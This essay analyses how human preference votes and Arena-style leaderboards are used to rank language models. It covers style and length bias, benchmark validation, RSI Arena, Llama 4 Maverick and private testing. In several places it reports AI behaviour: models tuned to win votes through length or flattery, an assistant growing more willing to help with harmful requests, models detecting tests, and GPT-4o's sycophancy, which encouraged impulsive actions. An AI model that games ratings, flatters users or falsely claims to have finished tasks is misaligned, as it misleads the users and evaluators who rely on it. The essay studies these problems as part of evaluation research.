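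Prolific has a commercial interest in this result, since companies have less reason to pay for human raters if a program can predict their choices. But the French data gave a similar figure. A model given the identities of the two systems and the formatting of their answers classified 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length and several measures of language raised this only to 64.2%. Measured style can still matter a great deal to a ranking, because it has a small effect on very many votes and neighbouring models can be only a point or two apart.

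Prolific's participants choose an overall winner and also rate the models separately on task performance, communication style, the flow of the conversation and trust. These ratings mostly rise and fall together, and a single factor explains 65% of their variation. Simply asking voters to judge substance apart from style may therefore not work well. Some people do separate them, since in about 17% of votes the winner lost on at least one of the four qualities. Prolific suggests that the single factor is why prediction stops at 66%, but the two percentages measure different things, so their closeness is probably a coincidence.

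HUMAINE's results on length disagree with those of the other arenas. Among votes on the same pair of models, the more verbose answer had about 4% lower odds of winning for each standard deviation in verbosity. One likely explanation is that Prolific used language models to score verbosity, and those scores may mostly reflect padding, whereas Arena and Scale count every token, including the useful ones. Prolific says that long answers win when their length comes from completeness. If so, voters like thoroughness and mildly dislike padding, and a correction based on token counts would lower the scores of thorough models.

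Prolific also re-ranked the models after removing the estimated effects of length, flattery and unfounded confidence. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. This suggests that those three features had little effect on the ranking, provided the language models that scored them did so accurately. The check doesn't cover features that Prolific didn't score.

The third of votes that Prolific cannot predict could be random or depend on some unmeasured quality of the answers or the voters. To find out, Prolific plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice. If no predictor could exceed 66% accuracy, people would repeat their own choices at most 66% of the time, unless they remembered them. If they repeated 80%, at least 80% of choices would be predictable in principle, but researchers would still have to determine whether the unmeasured quality was substance or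 style.

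## Benchmarks validated by their agreement with human votes

Although style affects how people vote, many researchers who build automated benchmarks already use impressions, in the form of Arena's blind votes, as their validation criterion. They check whether the benchmark ranks models in the same order as Arena, and report a high correlation as evidence that the benchmark works. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), which proposes a ranking method that uses language models as judges, tests the method's "validity" by its agreement with Arena. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which describes another automated method, calls Arena's scores "a trustworthy indicator of human preferences and general capabilities".

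Some evaluation methods are validated against something other than votes. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), for example, checks a new method against three mathematics competitions and reports correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. Votes are so popular partly because most everyday requests, unlike competition problems, don't have answers that anyone can verify.

### AlpacaEval and its length correction

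AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the answer from a fixed baseline model. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, so its own win rate is 50% by definition.

The judge liked long answers so much that a developer could raise a model's score just by asking it for more detail. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

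log-odds that the model wins = model term + length coefficient × tanh(length difference) + instruction term

The instruction term accounts for the baseline doing better on some instructions than others. The length difference is measured in standard deviations and passed through a tanh function, which flattens out, so a fifth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

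Suppose a model's own term is −0.5, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the length coefficient is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. Leaving aside the instruction term, the log-odds are −0.5 + 0.61 = 0.11, which is a win rate of 53%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.5, and the corrected win rate is 38%.

The correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. This is good evidence, independent of human votes, that the correction makes padding less effective at raising scores. But Dubois and colleagues also wanted the benchmark to represent human judgement better, and they tested that by comparing it with Arena, which they called a "silver standard". Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just above the usual threshold for statistical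 significance.

Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its votes still rewarded length. Correcting the benchmark for length nevertheless brought it closer to those votes, probably because the GPT-4 judge was even more biased toward long answers than the voters were.

The improvement did not last. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's April 2025 ranking, using 23 models.

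| Comparison | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, 38 models, ordinary votes | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Liu and colleagues, 23 models, ordinary votes | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Liu and colleagues, 23 models, style-controlled votes | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Liu and colleagues found that every benchmark they tested agreed with Arena less well than its designers had first reported. They suggest that this is because the newer models are stronger and therefore harder to rank. The length correction did help when they averaged AlpacaEval's ranking with another benchmark's, so it may still be useful. A benchmark's correlation with Arena is measured on a particular set of models, and a developer can't assume that it will hold for the next set.

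Arena-Hard is an LLM-judged benchmark built from prompts that Arena's visitors wrote. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that adjusting the benchmark for style raised its agreement with style-controlled votes, measured over pairs of models, from 94.4% to 98.6%. In Liu and colleagues' later comparison, the same kind of adjustment lowered the rank correlation with style-controlled votes from 0.91 to 0.88.

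Among the single benchmarks in that comparison, IFEval had the highest correlation with style-controlled votes, at 0.92. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, mostly about format, and a simple program scores the responses. Following format rules isn't what makes an assistant good, so a benchmark can evidently rank models much as voters do without measuring what voters care about.

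A benchmark that correlates highly with human votes among ordinary models can still be vulnerable to cheating. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

Liu and colleagues write that Arena is not a true "gold standard", because it may be biased and its data collection is opaque. They still use it because they have no better alternative.

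### DR-Arena and the problem of few models

The practice has spread to deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write reports. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated contest between these agents. A language model collects linked web pages on a current topic, then writes a question that requires several steps of reasoning and many separate facts, along with a checklist for marking the answers. If two agents do about equally well, the model asks harder questions until one is clearly ahead.

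Gao and colleagues treated the scores from Search Arena, Arena's ranking of models that search the web, as "human-annotated ground truth". Their contest's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Search Arena's. They also chose Gemini 3 Pro as the examiner because it led Arena's ranking for ordinary text.

The 0.94 comes from only six models. DR-Arena put the first four in the same order as the voters and swapped the last two, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35), or 0.94. Only six of the 720 possible orderings would agree this well or better, so the match is unlikely to be pure luck. But a second such swap elsewhere in the list would have lowered the figure to 0.89, and the voters' own order was far from certain. Their second- to sixth-placed models were within 17 rating points of one another, so the second would win only about 52% of votes against the sixth. The ordinary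 correlation between the two sets of scores, which accounts for the size of the gaps, was 0.74.

Gao and colleagues attribute the one swap to the voters. Their examiner penalised invented numbers, which they think voters overlooked because Claude Opus 4.1 wrote so well. They may be right, but if voters overlook invented numbers, their agreement with the examiner on the other four models is weaker evidence that the examiner judges accuracy well. Such oversights would also make it harder to interpret the result from an older benchmark, Deep Research Bench, which ranked the same six models in nearly the reverse of the voters' order (−0.90). Gao and colleagues present this as a sign that DR-Arena is better, but the voters could equally have favoured good writing over good research.

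A small audit provides better evidence. Two experts reviewed 30 of the contests and mostly agreed with the examiner's verdicts (0.91 after correction for chance), about as much as they agreed with each other (0.88).

### RSI Arena

Most comparisons between benchmarks and votes mix old models with new ones and small models with large ones, so almost any test of ability will agree with the votes to some extent. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, avoided much of this by starting every model from the same base. Ten AI agents, each running on a different frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3, received an NVIDIA model that had learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 of credit to pay for its own model calls. It chose its own data and training methods, with no human help. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,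 the idea of AI systems developing better AI systems.)

Huang and colleagues then tested the ten resulting assistants on 20 benchmarks. To combine benchmarks with different scales, they measured how far each assistant had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA's own finished assistant:

progress = 100 × (assistant's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA assistant's score − base model's score)

On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA's assistant scored 66.0, and the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra scored 46.0. The Astra-trained assistant gained 31.4 of the 51.4 points separating the base model from NVIDIA's assistant, so its progress was 61%. Each assistant's overall progress was its median progress over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA's assistant was well ahead of the base model. The Astra-trained assistant had the highest overall progress,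 at 76%.

People also compared the assistants in blind votes like Arena's, both online and at an AI conference in San Francisco. Huang and colleagues removed hasty and otherwise unreliable votes, which left 1,291. They based the ratings on the 795 of these that came from conversations without web search.

| Measure | Rank correlation with voters' ratings, no style control |
|---|---|
| WildBench (real users' requests, LLM judge) | 0.95 |
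| Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median length of answers in the arena | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 |
| Overall benchmark progress | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

The correlation for overall progress was 0.72 with style control. With only ten models, a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be chance. The results for the mathematics competitions therefore don't show that voters are indifferent to mathematical ability, let alone that they dislike it.

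There are more specific reasons to discount the two mathematics results. AIME has only 30 problems, and three assistants solved none of them. Only the assistant trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored above 20%. It scored 66.7%, but voters ranked it eighth of ten. The voters judged it under very different conditions from those of the benchmark. It had learned to reason at great length, and its correct AIME answers took a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning, but the voting site allowed only 2,048 new tokens per answer. In 8.6% of its answers there, the reasoning reached that limit and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

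GPQA's correlation of 0.77 with voters' ratings may also partly reflect which assistants reliably finished their answers, rather than their ability. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview left the required last line off 1,504 of its 1,584 GPQA answers and scored 2.3%. The Muse-trained assistant often did the same and scored 10.3%. Voters rated both among the lowest three.

### Shared quality or a shared liking for length

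The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. As the table shows, the typical length of an assistant's answers predicted its rating about as well as the benchmarks did. After style control, the two still predicted it equally well, at 0.72.

Huang and colleagues used Arena's method to estimate the effect of style in this first round of voting and again in a second round after further training.

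| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round (95% interval) | Second round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

In the first round, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of list items was associated with a gain of about 51 rating points, and the same increase in length with about 29. In the second round, the figures were about 68 points for length and zero for bold text. The intervals are wide and long answers tend to have more formatting, so these results don't establish that voters stopped caring about bold text within a week. Both rounds suggest that people rewarded longer or more heavily formatted answers.

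AlpacaEval showed that LLM judges, like human voters, often favor longer answers. WildBench and Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks that agree most closely with human votes, both rely on LLM judges. A correlation of 0.95 could therefore arise because judges and voters both recognize good answers or because they both favor long ones.

A rough check of the published scores suggests that length doesn't account for most of the agreement. If it did, adjusting the ratings for style should weaken their correlation with WildBench, but that correlation is still 0.88. WildBench scores correlate with answer length at about 0.79, yet holding length constant statistically (a partial correlation) leaves a correlation of about 0.87 between WildBench and the ordinary ratings. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, and the judge and the voters may share other preferences, such as for a confident tone.

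WildBench and the voting site also shared a source of questions, WildChat, which is a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Visitors to the site could write their own question or draw one from a bank that came mostly from WildChat. Some of WildBench's advantage over the mathematics competitions therefore probably comes from asking the kind of questions the voters asked. This similarity is a good reason for a company whose customers ask such questions to use WildBench, but it is weak evidence that WildBench measures general quality better than other benchmarks do.

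Length may also have been part of what people wanted from a good answer. The lowest-rated assistant, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers shorter than 150 characters 21% of the time. A voter who asked for advice and got one sentence had good reason to be dissatisfied.

### After the agents saw the votes

In the second stage, each agent received the conversations in which people had judged its assistant, including both answers and the vote. It then had three more days to improve the assistant. People then cast a new set of votes. NVIDIA's assistant was unchanged, so it served as the reference point for comparing the two rounds.

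Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's in the style-controlled ratings, with a median gain of 28 points. Benchmark scores rose by a median of only 2 percentage points of progress. The DeepSeek-trained assistant gained the most with voters, 172 points, but only 4 percentage points on the benchmarks. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its assistant to write more, but the Step-trained assistant gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length. The Astra-trained assistant kept its place although its answers became much shorter.

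The style-controlled correlation between benchmark progress and votes fell from 0.72 to 0.30. The correlation between changes in benchmark progress and changes in ratings was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These numbers don't establish that training on votes separated what people like from what benchmarks measure. With ten models, a change at least as large as the drop from 0.72 to 0.30 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the true correlation had stayed the same, according to a standard test. Huang and colleagues also point out that the agents had extra time and computing power as well as feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

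Much of the drop also depends on one assistant. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters but fell from 57% to 39% in benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the form that the scoring programs look for. If its progress had stayed at 57%, the correlation would have been about 0.59. A person reading its answers would hardly have minded a missing "Answer: B" at the end, so here the benchmark's fault may be larger than the voters'. (The same assistant also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, which the ratings did not reveal.)

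The ratings had also become harder to predict. The gap between the best and worst of the ten models shrank from 208 points in the first round to 132 in the second, while the uncertainty for most of them stayed at roughly 40 points either way. When models are closer together, random error makes up more of the differences between them, and any benchmark will correlate less well with the ratings. Changes between rounds are noisier still, because each contains the errors of two ratings, so the −0.19 is weak evidence that benchmark gains and preference gains are unrelated.

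WildBench's correlation with the second-round votes was still 0.79, which chance would not easily produce. This is the study's best evidence that an automated benchmark can keep tracking votes after developers have trained on them.

### Which abilities votes reflect

An overall correlation doesn't show which abilities voters respond to. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tried to find out with factor analysis, a technique psychologists use to reduce many test scores to a few underlying dimensions. They extracted eight dimensions, which they call skills, from the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. They then compared the 13 models that also had Arena ratings.

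Models with strong general language understanding and specialist knowledge tended to have high ratings. Precision (exact numbers and faithfulness to a source) and graduate-level reasoning were only weakly related to ratings. Models that did well on a skill combining logical inference with resistance to bias tended to have lower ratings. Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters reward fluency and apparent confidence and undervalue qualities that take careful checking.

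That conclusion fits what is known about quick votes, but the method would have produced some weak correlations anyway. Maimon and colleagues designed the eight skills to be uncorrelated with one another, and the squares of uncorrelated measures' correlations with any other measure can't add up to more than 1. Even a voter who valued all eight skills equally and judged them perfectly would therefore produce a correlation of only about 0.35 with each. This rule is exact for ordinary correlations across all 60 models but only approximate for rank correlations across 13. Voters may therefore care about precision even though its correlation with their votes is weak. The negative relation for inference and bias is harder to explain this way, though with 13 models it too could be partly chance.

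The comparison with simple averages also counts against judging a measure by its agreement with Arena. The average of the eight skills had a correlation of 0.73 with Arena, and the plain average of all task scores had a correlation of 0.86. A single task, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached 0.97. Luck probably helped, since it was the best of 44 tasks on a small group of models. But a researcher who took agreement with Arena as proof of validity would have to prefer this one task to the whole set of benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues argue instead that a profile of skills is more informative, because two models with nearly equal ratings can have very different strengths.

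Such findings depend heavily on which models are compared, as GPQA shows. Maimon and colleagues describe its relation to Arena as weak, and *Auto-Arena* reports 0.37 for nine models. The figure was 0.77 in RSI Arena and similar in the French voting data. A claim about whether voters reward scientific reasoning should rest on more than one of these groups of models.

### Fitting a benchmark to people's preferences

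Some researchers now use preferences to build a benchmark as well as to check it. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) does this for voice assistants. In 776 ten-minute conversations, people talked to one of seven audio models and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The models' average scores on 40 existing tasks correlated with satisfaction at 0.85, but there were large exceptions. Two models with the same average score, 0.575, had satisfaction ratings of 4.98 and 4.21.

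The complaints suggest why, since people objected most often to robotic speech (42.8%), stilted conversation (18.8%) and wordiness (17.2%), and much less often to being misheard (8.7%). Evidently, people like long answers less when they have to listen to them than when they can read them. However, the researchers had added the same separate speech program to five of the seven models, so some complaints about robotic speech were about that program. A buyer who planned to use a different voice would need to discount those complaints.

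Gan and colleagues then chose 100 benchmark questions and used regression to weight each one so that the weighted score would predict satisfaction. The correlation rose to 0.978, though they warn that this figure is inflated. They fitted the weights to six models at a time and predicted the seventh, but calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six used to fit the weights. With 100 weights and six ratings, a close fit to those six is almost guaranteed. The weighted scores still did better than unweighted ones in a separate test on held-out models only, which is more persuasive.

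Even a successful prediction of this kind may not measure what people liked. If the best-liked models also happen to be good at telling speakers apart, questions about this skill will receive large weights, although no user mentioned it. The prediction would then fail for a new model that sounds natural but confuses speakers.

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used far more data. They reweighted about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks, using the results of more than 4,000 models, and tested the new weights on larger models they hadn't used to set them. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, reweighting raised the benchmarks' correlation with a ranking by helpfulness from 0.15 to 0.71.

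Reward models, rather than people, supplied the rankings in this experiment by scoring each model's answers to IFEval's prompts. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the correlation rose only from 0.04 to 0.33, so the method's success depended heavily on which reward model supplied the target. If that reward model scores jargon or vague answers highly, as some do, the new weights will favour whichever questions the jargon-prone models get right.

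A company could still use such a benchmark to predict which new model its customers will like, as long as it keeps checking the predictions against real customers. It could no longer cite the benchmark's agreement with preferences as independent evidence of quality, because the weights were chosen to produce that agreement. To claim that the benchmark also identifies accurate or safe models, the company would need a criterion that wasn't used to set the weights, such as expert fact-checks or a record of what happened when customers followed the models' advice.

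## What happens when developers compete for votes

Tuning a model to win votes makes those votes weaker evidence of quality. Developers have good reason to tune for votes anyway. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses Arena's ranking.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, in early April 2025. The launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, cited an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Willison reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later added that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released. By 11 April, Arena had rated the released version, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

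People who compared the two versions noticed that the experimental one wrote longer, chattier answers than the released one and filled them with emoji. A commenter quoted in the newsletter thezvi joked that the way to win on Arena was to "start by praising the user". The experimental version fell when Arena's researchers adjusted the ratings for style, so presentation probably explains part of its success.

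A Meta spokesperson, quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this variant was "chat optimized". Arena replied, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review and promised to update its policies.

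The fall from second to 32nd looks worse than it was. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the gaps between scores were often small, and that even an older Qwen 2.5 model ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released version ranked 15th of 101 models at launch on an index of many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page.

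The Meta episode mainly shows how far a developer can move a model's rank by customising it, because nobody has published a comparison of how accurate or helpful the two versions' answers were. If voters preferred the experimental version because it was more useful, someone who treats impressions as the standard could reasonably argue that it was the better chat model and that Meta's only fault was to advertise a model its users couldn't get.

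### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared at the end of the same month, reported that Meta had tested many other versions on Arena without publishing their scores. Its researchers sampled contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta and 10 to Google, but these counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Developers could see how each private version had scored and choose which to release, and Arena published scores only for released models.

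The study also found that some companies received far more data than others. OpenAI received about 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from Reka, a small startup. Developers that serve their own models can keep every question visitors send to them. Those questions help developers prepare because some recur. In January, visitors repeated 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 word for word.

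To estimate the advantage, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. Against a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. Their scores on the exam benchmark MMLU hardly changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). The researchers interpret this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the test rather than improved generally. But training on real users' questions may also have made the model more helpful to people who ask such questions, which MMLU would hardly measure.

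Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, but it is still a reason to take Arena's objections seriously.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters several identical copies of one model. Voters see each copy with different questions and opponents, so by chance some copies score above their true rating and others below it. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be too high, even if every vote is honest. The table shows the average excess, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties.

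| Copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

With 1,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest rating among ten copies of a model is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 17 points, too high. Tripling the votes reduces the standard error to about 6 points. Going from 27 copies to 50 raises the highest rating very little, because each extra copy is less likely to beat the best one so far.

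*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of the second gap may reflect a real difference in how much people liked the answers.

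The study's simulation gave a much bigger gain, about 50 points from testing 20 versions, though its summary of findings gives 100 points from only ten. The simulated versions differed in true strength as well as luck, so the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed their strength varied.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, estimating the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since ties would reduce the 14 points in the table to roughly that figure. Arena added that the gain fades as new people vote. If a model is rated 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and then receives 24,000 more, the excess falls to 11 × 3,000/27,000, or about 1 point.

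Even so, 11 points can matter on launch day, when a company announces its rank. In the week of 31 August 2026, the leading text model scored 1507 and the eighth 1494, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese site IT之家. Eleven more points would have tied the eighth model with the second. Under the rating formula, voters would prefer a model 11 points ahead only 51.6% of the time, so the boost can bring publicity without indicating much about quality.

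*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, distinguishes luck from choosing a better model. If one version really is better, a benchmark should help its developer find it. This is a good answer to the charge that all private testing inflates scores, but it assumes that the version with the most votes is better. If a developer tests 27 versions and releases the one that flatters users most, that version can keep its advantage no matter how many new votes arrive, because new voters may like flattery too.

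LMArena also answered the more specific charges:

- **Identical copies.** Their scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but ordinary noise is what a developer exploits by publishing the better score.
- **Special treatment.** Any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and Cohere had itself tested nine since January, more than OpenAI or xAI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private tests by academic labs and suspects that many developers didn't know about the option.
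- **A hidden policy.** Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old rules had been unclear.
- **Open models' share of the data.** Arena put it at 40.9% instead of the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Most of this dispute is about definitions. The study's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%.
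- **Gains from training on Arena data.** Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the experiment didn't measure human votes.
- **Unequal exposure.** Arena showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and large companies tend to have several of the best models.

### What Arena changed

In September 2025, Arena began marking the score of any model that had been through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on it after its release. This rule covers more models than the original promise, which applied only to those tested alongside more than ten others. However, it doesn't specify how many votes are enough, while the promise had required 2,000 fresh votes.

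The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address the problem Maverick exposed. A developer that wants a ranking shortly before public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. An earlier version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed a developer to choose the standing instructions its public model received during testing. The current rules omit this provision.

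Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort a ranking when visitors' questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A multilingual model retired early in that period would have had little chance to benefit from the increase.

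Arena has not adopted the study's most important recommendation, which was to publish the score of every private version. The study also suggested a limit of three private versions at a time, but Arena's rules set no fixed limit. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and receive the conversations to help them improve their models. Fresh votes and the "preliminary" label reduce the effect of luck, but they don't stop developers from learning what voters like.

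### When a few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change which model came first.

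Both votes were surprising defeats for one of two closely matched versions of GPT-4, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry rating. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a defeat pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as a victory pushes it up.

The two leaders were almost tied, and the researchers looked for the most damaging deletions rather than random ones, so the result doesn't mean that the whole ranking depends on two votes. By the same method, removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changes the top team, and few people would conclude that basketball results are meaningless. It is sensible to treat near-ties as ties, but companies have little reason to do so when they can announce that their model is first.

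MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, was much more stable. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The researchers credit the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have been further apart in quality.

Dishonest votes are a separate danger. According to Huang and colleagues, Min and colleagues showed in 2025 that a few hundred planted votes among about 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking. Careless voting can also matter. In another study Huang and colleagues describe, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal. This should catch some careless and dishonest voters, though Arena didn't say how many in its announcement.

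### Are benchmarks easier to protect?

Developers also compete for benchmark scores, and a model can do well by memorising questions or exploiting the scoring rules. In October 2026, Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on the company's funding. Arena has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative, but the problem is real. Arena's visitors ask new questions every day, which makes memorised answers less useful.

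A different advantage of benchmarks is that an outsider can often detect cheating. Suppose a model scores 90% on a published set of mathematics problems. An examiner can write new problems of the same difficulty and keep them secret. If the model scores only 60% on those, the original score was misleading. The examiner must keep replacing the problems because a developer may see them when its model answers them. However, the correct answers don't depend on what the developer has learned about the examiner.

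The same check works poorly for votes, because a model trained to praise people will probably do well with new voters and new questions too. In RSI Arena, some assistants gained votes after learning to write longer answers. Collecting more votes cannot show whether such a gain is a real improvement. OpenAI had the same problem outside arenas in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

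Benchmarks with definite answers are easier to protect from gaming than votes are, provided someone pays for new secret questions. For writing, advice and conversation, which have no answer key, votes may still be the better evidence. Votes are most convincing when the developer had no chance to tune its model to the same voters.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena began as a university project and is now a large company. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). It makes money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so its customers can include the companies it ranks. A reputation for bias would hurt that business, but the arrangement makes outside scrutiny more important. Arena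 publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations but not the private tests.

Blind votes still determine Arena's main text ranking, but Arena has added several measures that don't rely on votes alone. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on multi-step tasks by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the files or ask for another attempt. In October, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the index's first results, while Claude Fable, the family that led the text ranking in September, came ninth.

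Developers can compete on these measures too, and the measures have had faults. Agent Arena's original "steerability" score recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and a model that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the rule in September 2026 so that getting things right the first time also counts.

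Arena's AutoEvals, another addition, are closer to voting. Since July, they have ranked models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences, according to the company's *Product Changelog*. These rankings don't require new voters, but a developer that learned what the reward models score highly could train its own models to produce it.

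## Whether people approve of answers that are wrong or harmful

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the flagship model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth or their own interests. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before launch, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of each test's results.

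### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

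Offline evaluations, fixed sets of tests run before release, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Experienced model designers also spent time with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked it.

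OpenAI launched the model because users who had tried it liked it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback showed that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

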